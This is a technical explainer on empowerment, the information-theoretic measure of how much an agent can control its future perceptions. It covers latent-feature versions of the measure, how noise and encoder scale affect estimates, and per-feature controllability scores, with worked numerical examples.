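# Empowerment in latent spaces: measuring how much an agent can control its own learned features

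## What empowerment measures

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent can reliably change what it will later perceive. The idea comes from research on artificial life, and people who train robots and software agents now also use it as a reward that doesn't depend on a task. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv wanted to spare designers of adaptive systems from having to write a new utility function, a formula that ranks situations as better or worse, for each system and task. They looked for one that would need only the agent's sensors and actuators. Their examples of the preference they wanted to capture include money, rank in a group of chimpanzees, and the board game Othello, where a player with nothing better to go on should keep many moves available.

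### Acting as sending a message

At each time step, the agent's sensor takes a reading and the agent performs an action. The action and the present state of the world together produce the next state, which the sensor then reads. Klyubin and colleagues treat the path from an action to a later reading as a communication channel. The agent is both sender and receiver, since it sends a signal by acting and its sensor picks up whatever part of that signal survives some steps later.

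Information theory supplies the units. The entropy $H(Y)$ of a random variable is the average uncertainty about its value: 1 bit for a fair coin, $\log_2 N$ bits for $N$ equally likely values. The mutual information between an input $X$ and an output $Y$ is the drop in the uncertainty about $Y$ once one knows $X$:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X) = \sum_{x,y} p(x)\,p(y|x)\,\log_2 \frac{p(y|x)}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\,p(y|x')}$$

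The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ depends on both the channel, described by $p(y|x)$, and how often the sender uses each input, described by $p(x)$. Channel capacity removes the dependence on $p(x)$ by taking the maximum over all input distributions, $C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$.

Mutual information is symmetric, so a mere correlation between actions and readings is enough to produce it. Capacity presupposes a sender who can set the input at will. For this reason Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define the channel by intervention: one sets the action from outside and records what follows. Empowerment is then the capacity of the channel from the actions $A$ to the later reading $S'$, for an agent that starts in state $s$:

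$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

For a horizon of $n$ steps, $A$ stands for a sequence of $n$ actions and $S'$ for the single reading after the last of them. The 2005 formula leaves the starting state implicit, but it can matter a good deal. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, describes a corridor of three cells in which an agent can go left, go right or stay. At either end it has 1 bit, since it can remain there or move to the middle. If it knows only that it is at one of the two ends, with equal probability, it has 0.58 bits, because it can no longer fully separate the effect of its action from that of its starting position.

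Capdepuy explains that empowerment is zero both when every action leads to the same reading and when readings vary at random, regardless of the action. Variety in what an agent perceives counts towards empowerment only if the agent can produce it on purpose.

### Two small cases

In one example, an agent on a grid can move to any of the four neighbouring cells or stay put, and a sensor reports its position. Nothing is random, so $H(S'|A)$ is zero and the capacity is the logarithm of the number of cells the agent can reach. In the open, it can reach five cells in one step, which gives $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into a wall, so it can reach only three cells, which gives $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits. In the open, the agent can reach 13 cells in two steps (3.70 bits) and $2n^2+2n+1$ cells in $n$ steps.

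The corner also shows why the definition needs a maximum. If an agent there picks its five actions equally often, it stays in place three times out of five, and the mutual information is only 1.37 bits. It gets the full 1.58 bits by choosing each of the two moves that change its position a third of the time, so that the three outcomes are equally likely.

Even infrequent noise can greatly reduce empowerment. If an agent has two actions, "left" and "right", and each takes it to the intended side 90% of the time and to the opposite side otherwise, it has the most control when it chooses both equally often. The two outcomes are then equally likely, with 1 bit of entropy. Knowing the action still leaves an uncertainty of $-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 = 0.47$ bits, so the channel capacity is the remaining 0.53 bits, little more than half of what it would be without noise. Capacity also depends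 on the kind of failure. If a failed action left the agent visibly in the middle, the outcome would always show whether the action had failed, and the capacity would be 0.9 bits.

Empowerment depends just as directly on what the agent can sense. Klyubin and colleagues put a pushable box on the open grid and computed empowerment over five steps. When the sensor reported only the agent's own position, every cell had the same value, $\log_2 61 = 5.93$ bits, exactly as if there were no box. When the sensor also reported the box's position, values near the box rose to as much as 7.79 bits. The agent's actions had the same effects in both conditions, but the better sensor let it distinguish walks that ended in the same cell with the box in different places.

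### Computing the capacity

With noise there is usually no formula for the best $p(a)$, and the standard method is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published independently in 1972. It improves a guess at $p(a)$ in rounds:

1. Give all $N$ actions, or action sequences, the same probability $1/N$. None may start at zero, because the later steps only multiply.
2. Compute the overall distribution of outcomes under the current guess, $q(s') = \sum_a p(a)\,p(s'|s,a)$.
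3. For each action, compute how far its own outcomes differ from that overall mix: $d_a = \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,\ln\frac{p(s'|s,a)}{q(s')}$.
4. Multiply each $p(a)$ by $e^{d_a}$ and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Actions with distinctive results gain weight, and redundant ones lose it.
5. Recompute $q$ and $d_a$. The average $\sum_a p(a)\,d_a$, divided by $\ln 2$, is the current estimate in bits. Return to step 4 until the estimate changes by less than a chosen threshold.

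In the corner of the grid, one round is enough to reach the exact answer. The three actions that leave the agent in place lead to the same outcome, which has probability 3/5, so each has $e^{d_a} = 5/3$, while each real move has $e^{d_a} = 5$. After rescaling, the three idle actions have probability 1/9 each and the two moves 1/3 each, and the estimate rises from 1.37 to 1.58 bits. Noisy channels generally take many rounds.

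Each round takes little computation when the channel is small, but the number of inputs grows exponentially with sequence length. With five actions there are $5^n$ sequences of length $n$, and the algorithm has to store a probability and an outcome distribution for each. Ten steps make 9,765,625 sequences, although on an open grid they end in only 221 different cells. Salge and colleagues describe one remedy, "impoverished empowerment", which keeps only the few sequences that contribute most and builds longer ones from their endpoints. With continuous states, the sum in step 3 also becomes an integral that one has to approximate by sampling. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) described this as too computationally demanding for a robot to run while it operates, and *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) noted that no generally applicable algorithm existed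 for continuous variables. The exact method is still used for small channels, as in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026). Larger systems need estimators that avoid the enumeration, for instance by treating the dynamics as linear or by training a network to infer the action from its result.

### What an agent could do and what it does

Empowerment is defined as a maximum, so it describes what an agent could do from a state, regardless of what it then does. Capdepuy distinguishes this potential flow of information from the actual flow, which is the amount of information an agent sends with the controller it has. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, call the two quantities potential and effective empowerment.

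In their illustration, eight trails lead from a mountain peak to eight villages, and a hiker at the peak never gets lost. The potential empowerment of the peak is 3 bits, even if the hiker stays there. Effective empowerment is measured for a particular set of behaviours. A hiker who knows two of the trails and takes each half of the time has 1 bit, and one who always takes the same trail has none. An agent that seeks high potential empowerment climbs to the peak, whereas a set of behaviours with high effective empowerment leads away from it in as many directions as possible.

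Potential empowerment is the largest effective empowerment that any repertoire achieves from the state, so even an exact measurement on one repertoire gives only a lower bound on it. A low value may mean that little control is possible from the state, or that the agent has learned little. Ji and colleagues point out that the methods that scale to images and continuous control maximise effective empowerment, and that recent work does not always distinguish it from potential empowerment.

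### Fixed plans, reactions and skills

The 2005 definition is open-loop, meaning the agent chooses all $n$ actions in advance and carries them out without responding to new observations. Most early work adopted this definition because a sequence can then be treated as a single large action. A closed-loop agent can base later actions on what it observes along the way.

A lamp is enough to show the difference. In the first step a coin toss turns the lamp on or off; in the second the agent may press a toggle switch or leave it alone. An open-loop agent has to decide about the switch beforehand, and whichever it decides, the lamp ends up on half of the time. Its empowerment over the lamp is zero. A closed-loop agent looks first. It can follow the rule "press if the lamp is off" or the rule "press if the lamp is on", and so bring about either result with certainty, which is 1 bit. (Capdepuy makes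 the same point about knowledge of the starting state with an XOR gate, whose output depends on whether two inputs differ.)

Closed-loop capacity is never lower than open-loop capacity because, as *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) notes, a fixed action sequence is one of the policies included in the closed-loop maximum. How much higher it is depends on the world. In a deterministic world with a known starting state, the agent has nothing to react to, so the same final states are reachable under both measures. Salge and colleagues expected the closed-loop version to differ little in most scenarios and to need much more computation. The lamp example shows that the difference may matter when the agent can observe chance events.

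The simple formula also fails when the agent acts on feedback. Knowing only whether the closed-loop agent pressed the switch doesn't reveal how the lamp ended up, so the mutual information between actions and outcome is zero even though the agent fully controls the lamp. Capdepuy instead uses directed information, which James Massey defined in 1990 for channels with feedback. For two steps, Capdepuy's form is $I(A_1;S_2) + I(A_2;S_2 \mid S_1,A_1)$, where each term measures the information an action adds about the final reading, given what the agent had done and seen before it. This gives the correct 1 bit for the lamp. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) treats this version as the appropriate starting point because it is more general.

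Ji and colleagues instead use skills as the channel's input. Skills are a family of policies $\pi(a \mid s, z)$, in which the index $z$ selects one policy and that policy then reacts to each state. For the lamp, $z$ would select either "end with it on" or "end with it off". The agent chooses $z$ at the start and keeps it fixed, so ordinary mutual information between $z$ and the outcome is again the right quantity. Effective empowerment becomes $I^\pi(Z; S_+ \mid s)$ for a given family $\pi$, and potential empowerment is its maximum over all families.

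The later state $S_+$ in this formula is the state a random number of steps ahead. The state $t$ steps ahead is chosen with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so the average look-ahead is 1 step at $\gamma = 0.5$ and 19 steps at $\gamma = 0.95$. The choice of $\gamma$ can change which states have the highest empowerment. On a grid of two rooms joined by a door, Ji and colleagues found high potential empowerment at the door and in the middle of each room with $\gamma = 0.5$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, it was concentrated around the door.

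### Why raw pixels make a poor output

The sensors in these examples have few distinct readings, but a greyscale camera image of 64 by 64 pixels with 256 levels can take about $10^{9864}$ values. No table of outcome probabilities can cover that many.

The other difficulty, which a faster computer would not remove, is that very detailed sensors can make empowerment useless for ranking states. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that senses its position and every action it has taken. Each action sequence then produces a different reading, so empowerment in every state equals the logarithm of the number of sequences (23.2 bits for ten steps and five actions). Their argument concerns sensors in general, but camera images come close to this case, because a footprint or a shifted shadow is enough to distinguish two walks that end in the same place. Capacity also ignores the size of a difference.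 In a noise-free image, changing one pixel by one grey level counts as much as moving to a different room.

An encoder $\phi$ is a learned function, usually a neural network, that turns an observation into a much shorter list of numbers, called its features. The latent space is the space of these lists. We can measure control over the features by using $\phi(S')$ instead of $S'$ as the channel's output. This can never raise the true capacity, because processing a signal cannot add information about its source. However, it makes the output small enough to model and can leave out details such as footprints and shadows. The value now depends on what the encoder has learned to keep. If the encoder discards the pushable box, the highest value on that grid drops from 7.79 bits to 5.93, even though the agent can push the box as well as before.

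## What control over a learned feature means

Latent empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later latent features. For an encoder $\phi$ and an agent that starts in state $s$, it is

$$\mathfrak{E}_\phi(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; \phi(S') \mid s)$$

With skills as the input, $Z$ replaces $A$, $\phi(S_+)$ replaces $\phi(S')$, and the maximum runs over families of skills.

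*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ordinary empowerment as a property of a state, the environment's dynamics and the action space. Latent empowerment also depends on the encoder and, if the features are continuous, on how much noise they carry. Two groups that train different encoders for the same robot can therefore obtain different values in the same room without either making a mistake.

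### Three places for a representation

The formula contains the encoder only once, but learned representations can also replace the starting state (the context) and the actions (the input). *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines the objective broadly, as mutual information between actions and future states or some representations of them.

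The encoder determines which effects count at the output, as restricted sensors do in earlier work. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, an agent in a three-dimensional block world knows the complete starting state, but only its final location enters the calculation, so a change to the blocks matters only if it alters where the agent can go. Salge's group chose this restriction because it directs the agent to states from which it has the most influence over its future location. The calculation is the same whether the agent lacks the other sensors or has them but leaves out their readings. A learned encoder restricts the output in the same way, except that its designer doesn't know in advance what it will leave out.

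As the context, a representation determines how much the agent knows about its starting point. In the corridor of three cells, partial ignorance cost the agent some of its control. On an infinite grid, in an example from the same paper, complete ignorance costs it everything: an agent that can move in four directions and senses its coordinates has 2 bits if it knows where it starts, and none if it has no idea. Salge and colleagues give the general rule for an agent that can tell only which context $K$ it is in, when the true state of the world is $R$:

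$$\mathfrak{E}_{\text{free}} \le \mathfrak{E}(K) \le \mathfrak{E}(R)$$

Here $\mathfrak{E}(K)$ is the average empowerment over contexts, $\mathfrak{E}(R)$ is the average over states, and $\mathfrak{E}_{\text{free}}$ is the empowerment when the agent knows nothing about its starting state. A coarse context does not reduce average empowerment if it merges only states in which each action has the same distribution of results.

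The way actions are encoded determines which action sequences the agent can choose. If the encoding covers only some of the possible sequences, empowerment is maximized over fewer options, so its value can fall but not rise. Skills can raise empowerment above its open-loop value because they are closed-loop, meaning that they choose each action based on what the agent has observed so far.

Using skills as the input also changes which starting states a representation can merge. Suppose that one button makes a game character jump and another makes it crouch, and that the two are swapped in half of all starting states. If the input is the button and the context hides the layout, the agent has no control over the outcome. It has 1 bit of control when the input is a skill, because the policy for "jump" can press the correct button in either layout, and an observer who sees the jump can name the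 skill without knowing the layout. In *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026) prove more generally that if the actions in two states have matching results, empowerment-maximising skills take the matching actions, and a representation of the starting state can merge the two states.

Many methods use one encoder for both the context and the output. *INFOrmation Prioritization through EmPOWERment in Visual Model-Based RL* (2022) maximises $I(A_{t-1}; Z_t \mid Z_{t-1})$, where $Z_{t-1}$ and $Z_t$ are the latent states before and after the action. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020) introduced Latent-GCE in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*. It encodes the first and last observations with one network and the action sequence with another, so the context, actions and output are all learned representations.

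Bastankhah and colleagues show that the context (where the agent starts) and the output (where it ends up) need different distinctions. Suppose an agent walks up to a door that chance has left either open or locked. "Beside the open door" and "beside the locked door" can share one representation as outcomes, because both are equally good evidence of how the agent got there. They need different representations as starting points, because the agent can do more next if the door is open.

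A small numerical example by Bastankhah and colleagues covers the opposite case, in which two outcomes of a choice offer the same future. A representation of starting points would merge these outcomes. When the researchers forced the representation of outcomes to merge them too, the computed empowerment fell from 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2, or 1 bit) to 0. A shared encoder causes this loss only if it merges what one of its two uses requires it to keep separate.

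### What an encoder can lose

Suppose that actions can affect the features only through the world, and write $F$ for $\phi(S')$. The chain rule for mutual information splits the information that $S'$ and $F$ jointly carry about the action in two ways:

$$I(A; S', F \mid s) = I(A; S' \mid s) + I(A; F \mid S', s) = I(A; F \mid s) + I(A; S' \mid F, s)$$

The term $I(A; F \mid S', s)$ is zero, because anyone who knows $S'$ can compute $F$ and learns nothing more from it. (It is also zero for an encoder that adds noise, as long as the noise has nothing to do with the action.) This leaves

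$$I(A; F \mid s) = I(A; S' \mid s) - I(A; S' \mid F, s)$$

Mutual information is never negative, so the features carry at most as much information about the action as the state does. This is the data-processing inequality. It holds for every $p(a)$, including the one that maximizes the information the features carry about the action, so $\mathfrak{E}_\phi(s) \le \mathfrak{E}(s)$.

The inequality can fail for features computed directly from the action, for instance by a network that predicts them. *Latent-Predictive Empowerment* (Levy, Allievi and Konidaris, 2024) uses such predictions, so it subtracts a penalty when they disagree with an encoding of the state the agent actually reached.

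The last term, $I(A; S' \mid F, s)$, is the loss, meaning the information about the action that is in the state but not in the features. The two capacities are equal exactly when this loss is zero for some $p(a)$ that achieves the full capacity over states. An encoder can therefore merge two outcomes without reducing capacity if both imply the same probabilities for which action the agent took.

Failing to perceive a box does no harm if the agent cannot push it. Salge and colleagues show two maps of a grid with such a box, one for an agent that perceives it and one for an agent that doesn't, and the maps are identical. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* suggests more generally that one can ignore whatever the agent cannot influence.

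That rule needs a qualification, because an uncontrollable feature is safe to drop only if it doesn't help to interpret the result. The open-loop agent with the lamp and the toggle switch has no empowerment over the lamp alone. But if the coin that set the lamp is still on the table, the coin and lamp together reveal whether the agent pressed the switch, and the capacity is 1 bit. An encoder that leaves out the coin because the agent can't influence it reduces the capacity to zero.

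### Re-encoding

Applying an invertible function $h$ to the features $F$ does not change the latent empowerment. The data-processing inequality gives $I(A; h(F) \mid s) \le I(A; F \mid s)$. Applying it to the inverse of $h$, which recovers $F$ from $h(F)$, gives the reverse inequality. The two sides are therefore equal for every $p(a)$, and so are the capacities. Examples of such functions include rotating, stretching or bending the latent space, and even renaming its points at random.

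This makes the exact quantity less selective than expected. A trained network rarely gives two different images exactly the same features. More often it shrinks the differences it doesn't use, so that a footprint moves the features perhaps a millionth as far as a change of position does. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that, as a result, in deterministic networks with strictly monotone activation functions such as tanh, the information a hidden layer carries about the input is infinite for continuous inputs and constant for discrete ones, whatever the network has learned.

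The same reasoning applies to an agent with finitely many action sequences in a deterministic world. If its encoder retains a trace of every difference between images, latent empowerment equals empowerment over raw pixels. The encoder effectively leaves out the footprint only if enough noise hides its remaining trace.

### Why the noise decides the number

Without noise, the capacity of a continuous channel is generally infinite. If an action can be any real number and a feature reproduces it exactly, the agent can encode a message of any length in the decimal places. Finite precision keeps the capacity finite in a simulation, but Salge and colleagues point out that a simulated deterministic system has no natural noise level, and the capacity can rise to the logarithm of the number of action sequences. Estimators for continuous features therefore add or assume noise. They also have to limit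 the size of the actions, because large enough actions would overcome any noise.

The simplest case has one action and one feature, $z' = k\,a + \eta$. The encoder determines the gain $k$. The action has a power (average square) of at most $P = 1$, and the latent noise $\eta$ is Gaussian with variance $N = 0.1$. The mutual information is the differential entropy of the feature, which is the continuous counterpart of entropy, minus that of the noise. Among all distributions with a given variance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, so a Gaussian input is best and the capacity is

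$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\big(2\pi e\,(k^2P+N)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(2\pi e\,N) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{k^2P}{N}\right)$$

For $k = 1$ this gives $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 11 = 1.73$ bits, and for $k = 10$ it gives $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 1001 = 4.98$ bits. The agent seems to have gone from about 3 distinguishable outcomes to about 32, although its body and its world are the same as before. A network could raise the value without limit in this way, at no benefit to the agent. (Salge and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues print the formula with the gain itself where this derivation has its square. Without the square, $k = 10$ would give 3.33 bits.)

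The result is compatible with the invariance under re-encoding because the encoder here stretches the signal before the noise is added. Stretching the finished feature, noise included, would leave the capacity at 1.73 bits.

When noise instead arises in the world, the encoder scales it along with the signal. If a gust of wind or a worn gear disturbs the action $a$ by $w$, the feature is $z' = k(a + w)$, and $k$ cancels out of the signal-to-noise ratio. The following table compares the cases, with a variance of 0.1 for each source of noise.

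| Where the noise arises | Capacity at $k = 1$ | Capacity at $k = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the latent space | 1.73 bits | 4.98 bits |
| Only in the world | 1.73 bits | 1.73 bits |
| In both | 1.29 bits | 1.72 bits |

With both assumed noise and noise in the world, a larger $k$ still raises the value, but never above the 1.73 bits that the noise in the world allows. One way to check a reported value is therefore to rescale the features, keep the assumed noise fixed, and recompute the value. If it changes a lot, it mostly reflects the assumed noise.

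The scale of the features matters because it can reverse the ranking of states by empowerment, and an agent that seeks high empowerment only needs that ranking. Suppose that the latent noise has a variance of 1 and the total power is 1. In one state the agent controls a single feature with gain 2, and in another it controls two features independently with gain 1 each. The first state has $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 5 = 1.16$ bits. In the second, the agent has to divide its power between the features and gets $\log_2 1.5 = 0.58$ bits. If all the features are multiplied by 10 while the noise stays the same, the values become 4.32 and 5.67 bits, so the second state ranks higher.

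Salge and colleagues reported such a reversal for a simulated pendulum when they raised the power limit, which enters the formula in the same way as $k^2$. Hanging straight down had low empowerment when actions were weak. With stronger actions, a ridge of high empowerment appeared around that position, and the empowerment-seeking controller left the pendulum hanging.

### Ways to settle the noise

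Every remedy has to settle how different two outcomes must be before they count as different.

Measuring noise in the world relies least on convention. But it requires a source of noise, which a deterministic simulator lacks, and a model that can distinguish randomness from uncertainty caused by limited experience. An agent that has seen little of a region predicts the results of its actions there poorly, and Salge and colleagues note that this uncertainty lowers the computed empowerment just as real randomness would.

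Another option is to add noise to the actions, so that the noise also passes through the world and the encoder. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) does this for a set of $K$ skills. In a deterministic environment without action noise, each skill follows one exact trajectory. The mutual information then saturates at $\gamma \log K$ if no two trajectories share a state after the start, however close together they run. (The factor $\gamma$ appears because, with probability $1-\gamma$, the sampled "future" state is the starting state, which all skills share.) With Gaussian noise of a fixed standard deviation $\sigma_a$ on every action, each trajectory spreads into a cloud. Nearby clouds overlap, so the mutual information reflects how far apart the skills take the agent.

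The convention here is to add noise of scale $\sigma_a$ to the actions, which limits how finely the agent can choose them. Capacity then doesn't depend on the encoder's gain, but in a simple linear world it doesn't depend on the physical gain either. A motor that moves the robot by a metre amplifies the action noise a hundred times as much as one that moves it by a centimetre, so one step has the same capacity with either motor. With action noise, capacity differs between states when they differ by more than a uniform gain, for example when one is next to a wall where several actions have the same result.

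Garg and colleagues also fix the noise in the latent space. They model the features of a skill's future states as a Gaussian with variance $d/2$ in each of $d$ dimensions. But their training constrains the scale of the features, because it matches distances in the latent space to how probable each future state is under each skill, and stretching the features would worsen the match.

Latent-GCE has no such tie. It also assumes Gaussian noise, and its capacity formula implies a variance of 1, but it is trained to reconstruct observations and action sequences from their codes and to predict the later features. If all the features are halved, the decoder can double them and reconstruct equally well, while the squared prediction error falls to a quarter. Training therefore favours a smaller scale, which with fixed noise means a lower empowerment value. Zhao and colleagues used normalised maps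 and relative standard deviations to compare their estimator with others, because the outputs were on different scales. *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel, 2019), which describes a forerunner of the method, reported that the embedding preserves the information-theoretic properties of the original dynamics. The embedding could preserve which states have high empowerment even if the number of bits still depended on the assumed noise.

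Normalising each feature, by dividing it by its standard deviation over a dataset before adding the noise, removes the free scale. The gain $k$ drops out, and the one-feature example gives 1.73 bits for any $k$. The unit is now the feature's spread in that dataset, so the same action counts for less when the data span a wider range. Normalisation also enlarges features that hardly vary. A feature that tracks a shifted shadow gets as much weight as one that tracks position, even if the network had scaled it down to almost zero.

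The remaining remedy is to sort each feature into a finite number of levels. As *Information Bottleneck* (2021) notes for the layers of a network, $d$ features with $m$ levels each can together carry at most $d \log_2 m$ bits, which is 16 bits for eight features with four levels. The width and position of the bins are set by convention. Salge and colleagues give the example of an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2 while the calculation rounds its position to whole numbers. At 1.5 it can reach 1.3 and 1.7, which round to different numbers, so its empowerment is 1 bit. At 1.0 all its moves round to 1, so its empowerment is zero, even though the line is the same everywhere.

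Very narrow bins, like an overly detailed sensor, give all states the same maximal empowerment value. Bins that adapt to the data, so that each holds about the same number of samples, make better use of the levels. But the bins must be the same for all states, or the values are not comparable.

It also matters whether the bins are part of the agent. If the network itself computes with only a few levels, the cut-offs between them limit what the agent can perceive, and *Information Bottleneck* shows that the mutual information can be computed exactly. If an experimenter bins the features of an ordinary network afterwards, the cut-offs exist only in the measurement. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) concludes that the resulting estimates reflect the estimator and the dataset more than the true mutual information. For example, *On Information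 Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) shows that when the bins are wider than the gaps between clusters of points, most points fall into one bin and the estimate is close to zero.

Additive noise doesn't avoid this dependence on geometry, according to *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023). These studies all concern what a layer reveals about the network's input, but an estimator that infers actions from features has the same problem. Its result is best understood as a measure of how many outcomes the agent can place further apart than the chosen resolution, so it means little unless that resolution is also reported.

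## How controllable a single feature is

Latent empowerment is one number for the whole latent vector, so it doesn't show which features the agent controls. Someone who wants to prune an encoder, or reward a robot for moving a particular object, needs a score for each feature. Researchers have based such scores on how much a feature changes, its mutual information with the action, and a comparison with what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

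### Selectivity

Bengio, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *Independently Controllable Features*, looked for features that an agent can change one at a time. They started from an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder $\phi$ and a decoder $g$ that rebuilds the observation from the features. Good reconstruction doesn't settle what each feature stands for, because one can apply any invertible function to the features, undo it in the decoder and rebuild the images equally well. The researchers therefore added a second criterion, the selectivity of feature $k$ when action $a$ leads from state $s$ to $s'$:

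$$\mathrm{sel}(s,a,k) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\frac{|\phi_k(s')-\phi_k(s)|}{\sum_{j}|\phi_j(s')-\phi_j(s)|}\right]$$

If an action changes one feature by 3 units, another by 1 and the rest not at all, its selectivity is 0.75 for the first feature and 0.25 for the second. A selectivity of 1, the maximum, means that only feature $k$ changed.

Each feature has its own policy $\pi_k$, and the system learns the features and policies together by minimising

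$$\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\tfrac12\|s-g(\phi(s))\|^2\Big]-\lambda\sum_k \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_a \pi_k(a\mid s)\,\mathrm{sel}(s,a,k)\Big]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of selectivity relative to reconstruction. (The earliest version used the logarithm of selectivity.) A round of training has three steps:

1. Encode and decode an observation, and adjust both networks to reduce the reconstruction error.
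2. For each feature, adjust the encoder so that the actions its policy favours change that feature more and the others less.
3. Adjust each policy, with the selectivity of its feature as the reward.

In the first test, an agent pushed a 2-by-2-pixel square around a small grid. Two of the four learned features tracked the square's horizontal position and two tracked its vertical position. Opposite directions, such as left and right, needed separate features because the researchers rewarded only increases in a feature. A plain autoencoder also rebuilt the images but did not separate the coordinates.

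*Independently Controllable Factors* (2017) extended the tests. The method still recovered the coordinates when the environment ignored the chosen action or replaced it with a random one, with a probability of up to 0.5. It also worked without the reconstruction term, though more slowly, on images of two handwritten digits that the agent could move separately. In MazeBase, a collection of simple 2D games, the agent had two identical "up" actions and one that combined "down" and "left". The method assigned both "up" actions to the same feature and gave the combined action no feature of its own, since "down" and "left" already accounted for it.

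Nothing in these worlds moves until the agent acts, and selectivity depends on that. Suppose we add a clock that advances by one unit per step. When the agent moves by one unit, its position and the clock each have a selectivity of 0.5. When it stands still, the clock has a selectivity of 1, so a policy for the clock can earn the full reward by doing nothing. *Independently Controllable Factors* acknowledges that its representation cannot account for ambient dynamics or the influence of other agents. It also notes that when the objects differ from scene to scene, it is unclear what a numbered feature refers to.

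Thomas, Beaudoin and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world*, replaced the ratio with a comparison between skills. Each skill $z$ is a vector that selects a policy and also describes the change the policy should cause. A score $A(h,h',z)$ is high when the actual change from features $h$ to features $h'$ resembles $z$, and selectivity becomes

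$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{A(h,h',z)}{\mathbb{E}_{\tilde z}\,A(h,h',\tilde z)}\right]$$

where $\tilde z$ ranges over the skills the agent could have chosen. The average over skills is a lower bound on $I(Z;h'\mid h)$, the effective empowerment over the latent features. This version has a firm link to empowerment, but it measures control over the whole latent vector and no longer over one feature. When Thomas and colleagues used policies of three steps, the model learned only some of the possible changes, and they describe the training as unstable.

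### Mutual information between the action and one feature

A robot arm can move an object only when it is close enough to touch it. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore measure control separately in each state. Their causal action influence is the mutual information between the action and one factor $S'_j$ of the next state, given the whole present state:

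$$C^j(s) = I(S'_j; A\mid S=s)= \mathbb{E}_{a}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(s'_j\mid s,a)\,\big\|\,p(s'_j\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the quantity $d_a$ from the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, computed for one factor instead of the full state.

Seitzer's group gives all actions the same probability instead of searching for the best action distribution. This is enough to detect control, because if a factor is independent of the action when every action has some chance of occurring, it is independent under any other way of choosing actions. But equal probabilities can understate the amount of control, as they did in the corner of the grid, so the score is a lower bound on one-step empowerment.

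To estimate it, the researchers train a network that predicts a mean and a variance for the factor's next value, given the state and an action. They then draw 64 random actions, treat the average of the 64 predicted distributions as $p(s'_j\mid s)$, and average the divergences of the individual distributions from it. *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2024) uses the same estimator to determine whether actions affect a given entity. It notes that the network predicts only one step ahead, so its errors do not compound.

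Seitzer and colleagues tested whether the score identifies the states in which an agent has influence over an object. Its average precision, which is 1 when every such state ranks above all the others, was 0.98 in a one-dimensional sliding game and 0.96 for a simulated robot arm. A signal that registered actual contact reached 0.78 and 0.77. The correct answers for the arm came partly from a heuristic about how far it can reach in one step, so the 0.96 is less certain. When the score was the robot's only reward, the robot learned within 2,000 episodes to grasp the object, lift it and hold it in the air.

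The method needs a state already divided into objects, so the researchers supplied the object's coordinates. They describe learning such factors from high-dimensional data as an open problem and report that networks sometimes fail to learn how the action affects an object.

### Comparison with a baseline

Causal action influence depends on the state, regardless of which action the agent takes in it. An arm near an object has the same influence over it whether it pushes the object or moves away, because it could have pushed the object in either case. Attributing a change to a particular action requires knowing what would have happened without that action.

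Doing nothing does not always work as a baseline, because some agents have no such action, as Seitzer and colleagues note, and inaction can have consequences. In *Did I do that?* (2021), Corcoll, Mohamed and Vicente give the example of an agent that stays beside a bomb and loses health. If the baseline is staying, the comparison shows no effect, although the agent could have avoided the loss. *Disentangling causal effects for hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2020) describes a similar case of an agent standing still while an enemy approaches.

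Corcoll and colleagues use the average effect of all actions as the baseline instead. If $e(a)$ is the change in the observation after action $a$, the controlled effect is

$$e_c(a) = e(a) - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde a}\big[e(\tilde a)\big]$$

The explosion happens whatever the agent does, so it cancels out, but the loss of health does not. However, the average can be a strange baseline for what is normal. Suppose the agent can stay, go left or go right, and only going right saves it from losing one point of health. The average change in health is $-2/3$. The formula subtracts this average, so it assigns only $-1/3$ to staying and $+2/3$ to going right, even though going right leaves the agent's health unchanged. The researchers call their measure of normality "far from ideal" and think that a system should learn it from context.

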